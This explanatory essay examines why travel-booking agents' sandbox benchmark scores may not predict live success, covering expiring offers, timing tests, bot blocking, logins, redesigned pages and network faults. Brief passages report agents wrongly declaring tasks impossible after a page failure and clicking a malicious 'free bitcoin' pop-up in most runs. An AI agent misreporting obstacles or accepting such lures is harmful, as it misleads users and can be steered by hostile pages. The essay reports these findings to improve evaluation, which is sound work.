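The bound treats the missing conditions as one block. Breaking live success into parts shows where to look for evidence. For a booking to succeed, four things have to be true:

- A: the agent has a sound plan.
- B: it gets access to the site.
- C: the chosen offer is still available, or the agent has successfully replaced it.
- D: the agent submits the booking correctly.

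The probability that all four hold is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

The rates in this table are illustrative, and no experiment produced them.

| Condition | Rate among attempts that met the earlier conditions | Attempts left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 0.90 | 900 |
| Access to the site | 0.85 | 765 |
| Offer available or replaced | 0.90 | 689 |
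| Correct submission | 0.80 | 551 |

Overall success is about 0.55, although no single rate is below 0.80. A travel-planning benchmark mostly measures the first row. Perfecting the planner would raise overall success only to 0.61 if the other rates stayed the same. The conditions can be met in any order, since an agent can plan again when a room becomes unavailable, but they must all hold by the end.

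*Where Did It Go Wrong?* gives a measured example with two conditions, though on replica sites. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 91.0% of tasks and completed 93.7% of the tasks in which it had found it. The product of these two rates is 85.3%, which matches the agent's overall success rate. For all six agents in the study, the product is within a percentage point of the overall rate.

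The calculation works because the second figure covers only runs that passed the first stage. Separate tests usually produce unconditional rates. For example, a checkout test might start every run with a suitable room already in the basket, even if the agent would never have found that room. Multiplying these rates is valid only if failures at one stage are unrelated to failures at the others.

Suppose that 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80 were unconditional rates, each measured over all trips. If the failures always fell on different trips, 10 + 15 + 10 + 20 = 55% of trips would fail, and the success rate would be 0.45. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, only 20% of trips would fail, and the success rate would be 0.80. Real failures are likely to overlap somewhat. A trip in August is harder to plan than one in February, and its rooms sell out faster, so multiplying the rates could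 understate the agent's success rate. Multiplying could also overstate it, for instance if an agent plans better by searching longer and loses more offers as a result.

An agent can also succeed more often on live sites than in a sandbox. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, each task has exactly one item that satisfies the request, and many tasks also include decoys that differ from it only on their detail pages. An agent that picks a decoy fails. On a live site, six hotels may fit a traveller's request, including some that opened after the designers made their snapshot, so an agent that overlooks one can still book another.

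Faults in a benchmark can also lower a score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined records of agents' runs on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. One strict measure gives an agent credit for a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate the ability of leading agents by nearly 50%. An agent could therefore do better live than in the sandbox, either because the real task is easier or because the test was faulty.

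### What controlled comparisons can establish

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that the meaning of a score depends on two decisions by the tester. The first is what to compare, such as language models or complete agents, each with its own harness. The second is which other conditions to hold fixed, which to match between candidates and which to vary on purpose.

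Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness and environment, the difference supports the claim that one model is better under that set-up. If separate teams built and tuned an agent around each model, the scores compare the complete agents, and the difference may not come from the models. A third design, which they call a test of robustness, tests one model or agent under several conditions chosen in advance to see whether a conclusion holds up. Even a good snapshot cannot measure robustness on its own, so for web search the conditions might be a fixed snapshot, snapshots from several dates and the live web.

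Trip+ uses the first design. Chen and colleagues ran all 18 models with the same lightweight tool-calling software, so the results support statements such as "with this software and these records, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of the traveller's earlier requests than GPT-5.4". A travel company choosing between two finished products needs the second design, because customers will use each product with its own harness.

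Zhu and colleagues compare controlled testing to a wind tunnel. To compare two wing sections, engineers mount them the same way and expose them to the same airflow. These controls make the measurements interpretable, but the results may not hold under other conditions. Similarly, keeping the harness and environment fixed lets researchers see what the model contributes in that particular setup.

They also accept that a sandbox may leave out things that happen in real use, but argue that a fair comparison requires matched conditions for all candidates, which a sandbox can supply. They add that WebArena shows a self-hosted environment can be both realistic and repeatable, and that testers have other options, such as repeated live runs in pairs. They see controlled and live tests as complementary evidence.

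This is a good defence of frozen tests as a way to compare models, but it does little for the developer with the 90% score, who wants to claim how well an agent performs outside the test environment. It also doesn't show that rankings carry over, since the model that wins a fair comparison in one environment may not win in another. Zhu and colleagues treat that as a question of robustness and concede that no finite set of variations can establish robustness to every real setting. They also acknowledge that a shared harness isn't neutral, because it may suit one family of models better than another.

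### Errors that compound

Controlled conditions do not help much if the test itself is defective. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that defects at different layers of an evaluation compound, and proposes the formula

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability in question, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ is how reliably the judges score the runs. Each lies between 0 and 1. If the three layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42 remains.

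Caban's evidence for the individual defects is fairly strong. In one audit he cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, even though the same benchmark understated the ability of leading agents. In another study, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so no single adjustment would correct the scores.

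Judging errors can be hard to notice. Caban gives the example of a program that grades answers about the capital of France by checking for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Measures of agreement between judges cannot reveal this mistake when a single fixed rule is the only judge. Four of the five benchmark configurations in the paper rely on such a rule, so Caban treats V₃ as undefined for them. The fifth, WebArena, uses a language model to judge some answers, but nobody has published a comparison of the model's judgments with human ones. Caban therefore gives no V₃ or total for any of the five.

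These defects also weaken the case for controlled comparisons. Caban cites evidence that language models used as judges favour their own outputs, or those of related models, strongly enough to distort rankings. If every agent faces the same biased judge, the comparison is still unfair even though the conditions match. The two papers are closer on this than their titles suggest, because Zhu and colleagues list judge bias among the problems their argument does not solve, and Caban accepts that current evaluations give some indication of which agents are better.

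Caban's formula is less convincing than the evidence about individual defects. The chain of four conditions for a booking follows from the rules of probability, but Caban presents his formula as a conceptual model, not a proved theorem. It assumes that the layers fail independently, and its three factors are different kinds of quantity: the overlap between two sets of tasks, the agreement between simulated and real results, and the agreement between judges. A developer therefore can't multiply a score of 90% by 0.42 and predict a live success rate of 38%. Errors in a score may also cancel out, for example when a lenient judge passes some bad runs and faulty tasks fail some good ones.

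Caban's numbers for WebArena also don't account for offers that sell out, which matters for booking agents. He sets V₂ at 1.00 because no language model plays the user, although WebArena's shop is a replica with fixed stock. Vanishing offers might instead belong in V₁, which he defines by comparing the test's tasks with an ideal set. If that set consisted of live bookings, and 30% of them involved conditions absent from the snapshot, V₁ could be at most 0.70. Caban estimates V₁ at 0.97 from published rates of scoring errors, which do not depend on whether a room can sell out.

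## Availability and prices that change while the agent works

On a live travel site, the seller offers a room or fare in response to a search. The offer ends when another customer buys it, the seller changes the price, or it expires. If an agent spends half an hour on the Lisbon trip, the offers it finds may end before it places the order.

### From search result to order

Duffel makes software that lets travel sellers book flights with many airlines. According to its *Offers*, a search returns a list of offers, each for particular flights at a particular price, and an offer typically expires within 30 minutes. The list is not fully up to date, so the seller's software should request the chosen offer again before booking, which may return a different price. Duffel's *Why should I refresh offers during the search and book flow* recommends doing this before customers enter their details, so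 that they don't fill in a form for a seat that has gone. Even after this second request, the seat may be unavailable when the order arrives. If the offer has expired by then, the customer has to search again.

Hotel bookings work in much the same way. *Create orders*, Booking.com's guide for companies that sell its rooms, divides a booking into a search, a preview and an order. The preview calculates the current price and returns a token, a code that the seller's software must send with the order. The token lasts 15 minutes, but the preview reserves nothing. If the price changes before the order arrives, Booking.com rejects the order and returns the new price. Booking.com's *Pricing troubleshooting* says that neither the price nor the room is guaranteed, even during those 15 minutes.

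Suppose the agent previews a room in Lisbon at 10:20 and asks the couple to approve it. They reply at 10:40, five minutes after the token expired. The agent now needs a new preview, which may show a higher price or no room at all.

Some airlines let customers hold seats and pay later. Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later* explains that the airline keeps the seats until a payment deadline but guarantees the price only for some offers, and that guarantee can end before the hold does. If nobody pays by the deadline, the airline releases the seats. If the airline changes the flight schedule before then, the attempt to pay fails. An agent therefore has to check the price of a held flight again before paying. Travelport, which connects travel agencies to airlines and hotels, has a separate request for this, described in its *Standalone Reprice*. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could hold the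 flights while it looks for a hotel, so that only the room could sell out during the search.

Checking again can still return outdated information. Booking.com's availability results may include a room that is no longer available because a stored copy has not yet been updated. Duffel's *A new order creation error code* describes a similar problem with flights. When an airline's pricing and booking systems are out of sync, the airline may refuse an order because the price has changed but still return the old price to a new request. An agent that retries until the prices match could therefore keep retrying for some time.

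An agent that relies on an AI search service may also receive old information. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) measures how old by asking each service for public numbers that only increase, such as the height of a blockchain. The researchers repeat the request every 45 minutes for about three days and look up each answer in their own log to see when it was last correct. This method wouldn't work directly for hotel prices because they go up and down, so the same price may have been correct at several times.

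The seller's booking system makes the final decision. In *Seeking Value*, Mills (2026) quotes Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant, which presented the interview series, as saying that AI can recommend but "the system of record has to commit."

### True when read, false when used

An agent can reason correctly from a price and still be wrong because the price changed before it acted. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) separates these errors from reasoning errors by grading each answer at both the time of evaluation, T, and the time the agent's data was last refreshed, T_eff. An answer that is wrong at T is a freshness error if it was correct at T_eff, and a reasoning error if it was wrong then too.

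Suppose a hotel in Lisbon costs $1,050 at 10:00 and $1,150 from 10:20. An agent that read the page at 10:00 and reports $1,050 at 10:30 has made a freshness error. If it reports $950, it has made a reasoning error. In a snapshot the price is the same at both times, so a freshness error cannot occur.

ChurnBench simulates a company's records of users, software licences and contracts, which change from day to day. Singh and colleagues gave an agent 180 questions about these records. When the stored data was refreshed on a schedule, the agent made four to seven freshness errors, whether the store was one, 14 or 28 days old. With refreshing turned off, it made 45 at 28 days, compared with 4 when refreshing was on. Staleness thus depended on the time since the last refresh and how fast the records changed, and little on the age of the store. A booking agent likewise needs to recheck fast-changing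 items more often. ChurnBench does not test whether an agent would do so during a task, because its records stay fixed while the agent works.

A web page can change between the time an agent reads it and the time it acts, even if only a few seconds pass. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 10 open-source browser agents on pages where prices, stock, layouts or time limits change while the model is deciding what to do. In one test, the agent has to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks, so the correct action is not to buy. Every agent failed on at least one type of change.

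Jiang and colleagues also built a safeguard that monitors the page while the model is thinking and cancels the click if something relevant has changed. It shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but it can detect only changes that reach the agent's browser. If another customer takes the last room and the page does not refresh, the agent will get no sign of it until the seller rejects the order.

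### Sold out in the snapshot and sold out during the task

In a frozen test, ticket availability is stored data, so a museum that has no 14:00 tickets when the task starts will still have none when it ends. On a live site, the museum may have tickets at 10:00 and be sold out by 10:20, while the agent is still working.

*WorldTravel* (2026) tests whether an agent can plan around availability that is fixed in advance. Its 150 tasks cover trips to five European cities, and the agent reads more than 2,000 static web pages modelled on real booking sites. The designers block certain time slots, often until only one itinerary still works. The agent must notice which slots are unavailable and fit attractions, meals and journeys around them. The designers left out random delays so that they could check every answer automatically.

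GPT-5.2 did best of the 10 models tested, producing a workable schedule for 32.67% of tasks when given the information as text and 19.33% when it had to read screenshots of the pages. People managed 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks. The lower score with screenshots suggests that reading availability from a page is difficult. But no model exceeded 36.67% even with all the relevant information extracted into a structured form, so most of the failures probably come from scheduling. The overall score combines blocked slots with about 15 other constraints per task, and it does not measure how often an agent tried to use a slot that was sold out.

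If something sells out during the task, the agent has to look again at a page it has already read to notice. The task may also become impossible, because there may be flights and a hotel within the couple's budget when the agent starts but none 20 minutes later. The judge needs to know what was on sale when the agent placed its order or gave up, since a judge using a list from the start of the run could mark a correct refusal as a failure.

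The agent also has to decide whether its original instructions cover the replacement. Suppose it has chosen flights for $1,700 and a hotel for $1,100, and the hotel sells out. Another suitable hotel costs $1,250, which brings the total to $2,950, still under the $3,000 limit. The agent can reasonably book it if the couple asked for any hotel within the budget, but should ask them again if they had approved the original hotel specifically. When an order is unavailable, Booking.com advises its partners to refresh the data and have the traveller review the updated order. If the only remaining hotel costs $1,350, the total is $3,050, and the agent needs a new instruction to book it.

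### How speed affects the chance of a sell-out

A simple model shows how much the agent's speed can matter. Suppose each item in a trip disappears at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that a given item is still available after t hours is e^(−λt). If n items disappear independently, all of them are still available with probability e^(−nλt), so

P(at least one disappears) = 1 − e^(−nλt).

Suppose an agent finds an outbound flight, a return flight, a hotel room and a timed museum ticket, then orders all four 30 minutes later. If each item becomes unavailable at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the chance that at least one is gone by then is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. At a rate of 1 per hour, it is about 86%. These rates are illustrative, and they would be lower in a quiet week in February than on a holiday weekend.

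| Time between finding the items and ordering | Each disappears at 0.1 per hour | Each disappears at 1 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3% | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 18% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 55% | more than 99.9% |

Scores on a frozen test don't reflect this difference. Suppose a slow agent takes 30 minutes and solves 90% of tasks in a sandbox, while a fast one takes five minutes and solves 80%. If each item disappears at a rate of 0.1 per hour and neither agent can replace a lost one, the slow agent completes about 74% of live trips and the fast agent about 77%. The live ranking is then the reverse of the sandbox ranking, even though both sandbox scores were accurate.

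The penalty grows if an agent has to start over after a loss. With four new items each time, it needs e^(nλt) attempts on average. At λ = 1 per hour, the 30-minute agent would need about 7.4 attempts, or 3.7 hours, and the five-minute agent about 1.4 attempts, or seven minutes. The slower agent would therefore take about 32 times as long to finish, although each attempt takes only six times as long. Real agents can usually keep the items that remain, so this calculation overstates the delay, but it shows why slow replanning is risky when offers disappear quickly.

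Rechecking prevents most failed orders, but the agent still has to replace any items that disappeared earlier. If it checks all four items one minute before ordering, the chance that one disappears in that last minute is about 0.7% at the lower rate and 6% at the higher one.

Several items in a trip can disappear at once. If each of four items disappears at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the chance of losing at least one within half an hour is between 4.9%, if all four always disappear together, and 19.5%, if no two ever do. It is about 18% if the losses are independent, but may be well below that if one event, such as a festival, drives demand for everything. However, the trip is harder to repair when several items disappear together.

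### Scripted disruptions

A test can introduce change by describing it in the task. *TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,000 travel plans with a disruption such as a cancelled flight, an overbooked hotel or a sold-out attraction. The model receives the original plan, a description of the disruption and the traveller's attitude to change, then writes a new plan. Half the travellers are flexible, and the rest want to stay as close to the original plan as possible.

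GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models overall, addressed the disruption in 89.5% of three-day plans, but only 29.4% of its revised plans passed all the checks on common sense and the traveller's requirements. The corresponding figures were 81.8% and 42.0% for five-day plans, and 79.8% and 32.5% for seven-day plans. The two measures need to be read together, because the smaller model Phi-4 mini addressed every disruption in the seven-day plans, yet only 3.1% of its revised plans passed.

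Three experts who reviewed 100 revised plans found that the replacement was sometimes unavailable too. In one case, the model replaced an evening tour of underground gardens, which darkness had ruled out, with a visit to a zoo at 19:30. An agent could make the same kind of mistake with tickets, replacing one sold-out museum with another.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The design would also limit tests of newer models, because Karmakar and colleagues tell the model exactly what went wrong, and nothing else changes while it writes the new plan. The traveller's stated tolerance also largely determines how far the agent may depart from the original plan. TripTide therefore tests how well an agent repairs a plan once it knows about a problem, much as the disruption messages in Trip+ do.

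*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares three strategies for such repairs, using trips based on the TREK benchmark. The agent starts with an accepted itinerary and an updated database in which parts of that itinerary are no longer available. There are 500 trips with one disruption and 200 in which two or three parts fail together. In 125 of the single-disruption trips, the traveller requires a hotel that is unavailable, so the right answer is that no repair exists. The researchers measure how many accepted parts each strategy preserves and how much computation it uses. The combined disruptions are useful because a new flight time may make an otherwise suitable hotel or attraction impossible. But the agent again receives the updated world in advance, and no more items sell out during a slow repair.

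### Simulated time in StoreBench

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tests agents in a world that changes repeatedly over a long task. An agent runs an online clothing shop for 30 to 45 simulated days, or for a full year in a separate task. Customers place orders, suppliers change their prices or withdraw products, and rival shops compete for sales. The simulation announces some shocks in advance and hints at others. The agent gets no warning of the rest and can detect them only from its own sales.

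The agent has 29 tools and a limited number of operations in each 12-hour period. Nearly every tool call uses one operation, so checking a report leaves one fewer for shipping an order. The clock advances when the agent uses its last operation or ends the period early. No simulated time passes while the model generates its next call, even if that takes an hour.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues compare the agents with simple programs that follow fixed rules. The best program passed 97% of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of seven models in the main test, passed 49%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came next at 36%. A run passes if it exceeds a threshold set from the rule-based programs' results, so these percentages are not rates of completed orders. Human experts passed 39% but had a slightly higher average score than DeepSeek, 0.708 against 0.700. The human figures come from one selected attempt per task,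 with a retry allowed, while the models' figures average three attempts.

The results are good evidence that current models can struggle to manage a changing business, even with unlimited time to think. They are less informative about booking a trip, because the agent is the seller and the simulated world stays fixed within each 12-hour period. A supplier cannot raise a price between the agent's check and its order in the same period. Simulated time depends only on actions, which helps researchers because a busy server or a slow model does not change the test. But this design also removes the effect calculated above, where a slower agent loses more offers.

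### Time that passes while the model thinks

*ARE* (2025), a platform from Meta for building agent tests, lets the simulated clock run while the agent works. Designers can schedule an event for a particular time or make it follow another event. The clock includes the time a model takes to respond, so a message or cancellation can arrive while it is still reasoning. If the agent chooses to wait, the simulation skips ahead to the next event so that testers don't have to wait for hours in real time.

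*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,120 scenarios, built with ARE, on a simulated smartphone with apps for messages, calendars, shopping and taxis. Some scenarios test timing. In one, the agent asks several colleagues who will order a cab, then has to order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. An otherwise correct action fails if it falls outside the permitted time.

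To isolate the effect of speed, the researchers reran the timing scenarios without counting the model's thinking time. GPT-5's score at its high reasoning setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The tasks were the same, so GPT-5 could evidently do about a third of them but was too slow to finish any in time.

The three reasoning settings of GPT-5 show the trade-off more directly. The "execution" column gives GPT-5's success on scenarios that require a long sequence of actions but have no tight deadline.

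| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution | Timing, with thinking time counted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

With more reasoning, the execution score more than doubled, but success on the timing scenarios fell to zero. The high setting would therefore have looked better in a test without a running clock. These are 2025 models, and faster ones may have less trouble with timing. Part of the difficulty came from the harness, which made one tool call at a time although some scenarios needed several actions within a short interval. The percentages do not transfer to hotel bookings. Raghuvanshi and colleagues note that the timing scenarios last at most five minutes, while a real booking deadline may be 15 or 30 minutes away.

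Gaia2 also gives the agent more help than a travel site would, because by default it notifies the agent of new emails, messages and calendar events. When a room sells out, a travel site usually doesn't notify the people who were looking at it, so the agent has to decide for itself when to check again. Even for a held flight, Duffel does not notify the seller of a schedule change until someone has paid.

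StoreBench and the test by Jiang and colleagues also lack competition between buyers, such as several agents trying to book the same last room, where one agent's success would cause another's failure. The rivals in StoreBench are shops competing for customers. Jiang and colleagues include an auction, but its current bid rises from $500 to $700 on a fixed schedule.

Gaia2's clock also stops when the agent hands control back to the user, so no offer expires while the agent waits for an answer. On a real site, offers keep expiring during the wait. An agent that asks about every small price change may therefore lose rooms that a less cautious agent would have booked, but one that never asks may buy something the user did not want.

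## Blocked access, logins, changed pages and network faults

On a live site, an agent may fail before it finds an offer, because the site blocks it as a bot, asks for a login or fails to load. In the illustrative chain of four conditions for a booking, the probability of access to the site was 0.85. In one recent set of experiments, it was closer to 0.62.

### Bot detection and location

Bot-detection software estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. If it suspects a program, the site may show a CAPTCHA, slow the visitor down or refuse to serve the page. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents 153 resettable replicas of real websites, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks (about 114 of 300) in its experiments. The blocked runs provide no evidence about the agent's planning.

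The block rate depends on the tester as well as the websites. *Back to Basics* (2026) found that bot checks became more frequent as the number of requests from one network address rose. A laboratory running 300 tasks sends far more requests than a couple planning one trip, so its block rate may be higher than the one they would face. It may be about right for a company that runs thousands of customers' agents from the same servers.

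Blocking also depends partly on chance. WebHarbor compared three agents task by task on Online-Mind2Web, and only 139 of the 300 tasks were valid for all three. If the same 38% of tasks had been blocked every time, 186 would have remained. If each agent had been blocked independently, about 71 would have remained (300 × 0.62³). The actual number falls between these, which suggests that some sites block nearly every automated visitor and others do so only occasionally. This calculation is rough because it assumes that all three agents were blocked at the same rate and that nothing else made runs invalid.

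A site may also refuse visitors from some countries or show them different offers, so an agent on a server in Frankfurt may not see what the couple would see in Toronto. No experiment described here isolates this effect. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues made all their observations from Ontario, and they now record the network location of each one.

### Refusals that are not the agent's fault

A failed run on a live site can mean that the agent made a mistake or that the site would not serve it. The merchant-side benchmark of de Valois-Franklin and colleagues separates the two by keeping the buyer's request the same and comparing merchants. It also compares three kinds of visitor. Two identify themselves as automated: a simple program that downloads pages, and a browser running without a visible window. The third is an AI assistant in a person's own browser, where the person is present and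 approves each step. When a site blocks one of the self-identified automated visitors, the researchers record the barrier and stop there.

In a check of 555 merchants' home pages, neither declared visitor could read 105 of them (19%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites. The sample had only 35 travel sites, so the share among similar sites could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 59%. All the merchants were ones that two payment companies publicly name as clients, and a visitor that can read a home page may not be able to read the search results behind it.

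One of the four merchants assessed more fully was an airline, where both declared visitors met the same barrier on every page they requested. The assistant in the person's browser could read the airline's pages and used them to settle six of the seven conditions in the buyer's request. An ordinary live test would have recorded two failures and a near-success, and readers might have attributed the difference to better reasoning.

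The benchmark avoids this by marking each check as passed, failed or unknown. A barrier fails the checks on access, but everything behind it is unknown. If L is the weight of the checks passed and C the weight of those with a known result, the merchant's score out of 100 must lie between

100L and 100(L + 1 − C).

For the declared visitors at the airline, L was 0 and C was 0.15, so the score could be anywhere from 0 to 85. A single figure would mislead. Two other merchants each scored 50 on the checks with a known result, but the possible scores ranged from 45 to 55 for one and from 7.5 to 92.5 for the other, where a barrier hid the offer and policy pages.

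These four assessments are illustrations, since each relies on one visit and the verdicts of one rater, an AI assistant directed by an author. The scoring method would also suit agent benchmarks. A site may also admit the agent but publish too little information for a decision, like the resort page without a tax figure. In a larger assessment, a declared visitor could work out the full price at only 18 of 330 merchants with online stores.

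### How to count blocked runs

Akkil and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard way of counting blocked runs. WebVoyager's designers tried to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, but some of the sites they chose, including Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, now sometimes show them. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs.

Recent papers have handled blocked runs in at least three ways. *WebHarbor* excludes invalid runs, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA, and with those runs excluded, its small agent succeeded on 70.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. In *Avenir-Web* (2026), a task ends when the agent meets such a barrier, which lowers the success rate. *Back to Basics* removes a whole website if at least half of the runs there end in a report of a bot check or similar barrier. This rule removed nine sites, and the paper warns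 that its scores are not comparable with scores on the full set.

The rule for counting blocked runs can affect a score more than the choice of model. If an agent succeeds on 70.4% of valid runs and sites block 38% of all runs, it succeeds on 0.62 × 0.704, or about 44%, of all tasks. This example is only illustrative, because 38% may not be that agent's block rate. The table applies four rules to the same hypothetical results, which are 300 tasks with 114 blocked runs and 131 successes. For the third rule, 100 of these hypothetical tasks are on sites that block most runs, with 90 blocked runs and 7 successes.

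| Rule | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out blocked runs | 131/186 | 70% | How often does the agent succeed once a site admits it? |
| Count blocked runs as failures | 131/300 | 44% | How often does a request like these succeed under the test's conditions? |
| Remove sites that block most runs | 124/200 | 62% | How often does the agent succeed on sites that usually admit it? |
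| Treat blocked runs as unknown | 131/300 to 245/300 | 44% to 82% | How often might the agent succeed if no site blocked it? |

A researcher comparing how well two models navigate websites would want the first figure. The couple booking a trip would want the second, if sites treat their agent like the one in the test. The fourth figure is a range because the blocked tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. Airlines, for example, may have stricter bot detection and more complicated forms than the average site.

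The rule for counting blocked runs can also change which agent looks better. Suppose agent A is blocked in 50% of its runs and succeeds in 80% of the rest, while agent B is blocked in 20% and succeeds in 65% of the rest. A leads by 80% to 65% if the researchers leave out blocked runs, but B leads by 52% to 40% if they count those runs as failures.

WebHarbor reports that changes to websites had made about 141 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks (22%) outdated. Real customers do meet bot checks, but they no longer need to book a hotel for January 2024. Counting outdated tasks as failures would therefore distort the scores, so it makes sense to update or drop them.

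### Logging in

Frozen tests often start with the agent already logged in, as REAL does. To see how much this helps, the WebHarbor team ran four small models on 226 WebArena tasks, once with automatic login and once with the agent logging in itself, using a username and password from the task description.

| Model | Success with automatic login | Success when the agent logs in | Difference in points | Net tasks lost |
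|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 17.3% | 15.5% | 1.8 | 4 |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | 26.1% | 21.2% | 4.9 | 11 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 3.6 | 8 |
| WebHarbor-4B | 28.8% | 26.1% | 2.7 | 6 |

The models were solving few tasks to begin with, so even these small drops mean that each lost between 9% and 19% of its successes. All four results are drops, but their exact sizes are uncertain. WebHarbor-4B did better on the GitLab tasks when it had to log in (30.4% against 25.0%), though the extra step is unlikely to have helped it. On the discussion forum, it fell from seven successes in 26 tasks to one. Much of the difference on any one site may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

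The experiment covers the easiest kind of login, in which the agent only needs to enter a password it already has. A live travel site may also send a code to the customer's phone, especially if the request comes from an unfamiliar device. A stronger model would probably type a password reliably, but it would still have to wait for the customer to pass on the code. If the couple are asleep when the code arrives, their fare may expire before they see the message.

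### Redesigned pages and pop-ups

Some agents save procedures that worked, such as the clicks needed to filter a list by price, and reuse them later. SkillShift-Bench tests these procedures when the website changes but the task stays the same. It uses 355 tasks on self-hosted copies of GitLab (for managing code), Magento (for online shops) and WordPress (for publishing content).

Four methods learned procedures on one version of each site. The researchers then tested them on that version and on another with a different release or visual theme. They tested each version unaltered, with changes to the layout and page code, and with pop-ups that blocked the page until the agent dealt with them. They checked by hand that every task could still be solved in all six conditions. The table gives the four methods' average success rate, calculated from the published results.

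| Condition | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 46.4% | 35.5% |
| Altered layout and page code | 41.1% | 29.4% |
| Blocking pop-ups | 22.0% | 15.4% |

Moving to a changed version lowered scores by about 11 percentage points. Pop-ups on the familiar version lowered them by 24 points, although most people dismiss a cookie notice without thinking.

The saved procedures became less reliable. With the method called ASI, 10% of the procedures the agent tried failed on the original site, and 55% failed once pop-ups appeared. But agents using ASI tried a saved procedure only about once in six tasks, and those using another method, WALT, about once in eleven. So most of the added failures must have come from ordinary clicking and typing, which suggests that agents without saved procedures would have trouble too.

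Chen and colleagues recovered part of the loss by changing how the agent chose its next action. Their software checks which proposed actions are possible on the current page, then has a language model choose among them. With GPT-5 mini and the same saved procedures, average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. On the original version with pop-ups, it rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so leading models of late 2026 may well cope better.

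### Slow and failed loading

WAREX adds faults to existing benchmarks. It places a program called a proxy between the agent and the website, which can pass a page on unchanged, delay it or replace it with an error. Neither the agent nor the site needs to be modified, so *WAREX* could test agents on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager under three kinds of fault:

- A network error, in which the agent waits 10 seconds and then receives an error page.
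- A server error, in which the site returns an error code such as 500.
- A JavaScript delay, in which the scripts that make a page work arrive 10 seconds late, leaving images or buttons missing or broken.

In each case, the researchers expected the agent to refresh the page, as a person would. They repeated the network and server tests with an instruction to refresh after a temporary error. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o.

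| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

Network errors eliminated 70% to 95% of successes. On WebArena, the average run also fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent tended to report immediately that the task was impossible. Benchmarks such as TREK reward an agent for recognising an impossible trip. On a live site, an agent that mistakes a failed page for an impossible trip could tell the couple that there are no flights to Lisbon.

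Part of the weakness was in the harness. One extra instruction restored almost all of the lost successes on WebVoyager and some of those on WebArena. It did not help with network errors on REAL, where the agent solved four tasks instead of five. Even without this instruction, the WebVoyager agent coped better with server errors, because its harness sends it to Google when a page fails, where it can continue.

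Slow scripts hardly changed WebVoyager's score but had more effect on WebArena and REAL, because their simpler sites load fewer scripts and each delay disrupts more of the page. The software controlling the browser also mattered. Agents that used Playwright did notably worse with delays of more than five seconds, but the agent that used Selenium was affected only by delays of more than 30 seconds.

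These drops apply only to runs in which the testers caused a fault, so they do not show how much faults lower success in everyday use. If 5% of live tasks met a network error like the one in the WebVoyager test, overall success would be 0.95 × 42% + 0.05 × 2%, or 40%, a loss of two points. To predict live performance, a developer would need to know how often pages fail as well as how the agent responds. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its scores on WebArena and REAL are so low that other effects are hard to measure.

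WAREX also included a malicious pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated website. Three models clicked the accept button in 87% to 98% of REAL tasks. An agent on a live site therefore needs to clear ordinary pop-ups quickly, as SkillShift-Bench requires, without accepting whatever they offer.

### Permission to book

A site's operator may block agents even when the site is working. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines said it would ban AI agents from booking flights for travellers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) notes that many consumers are turning to agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots for tasks including purchases.

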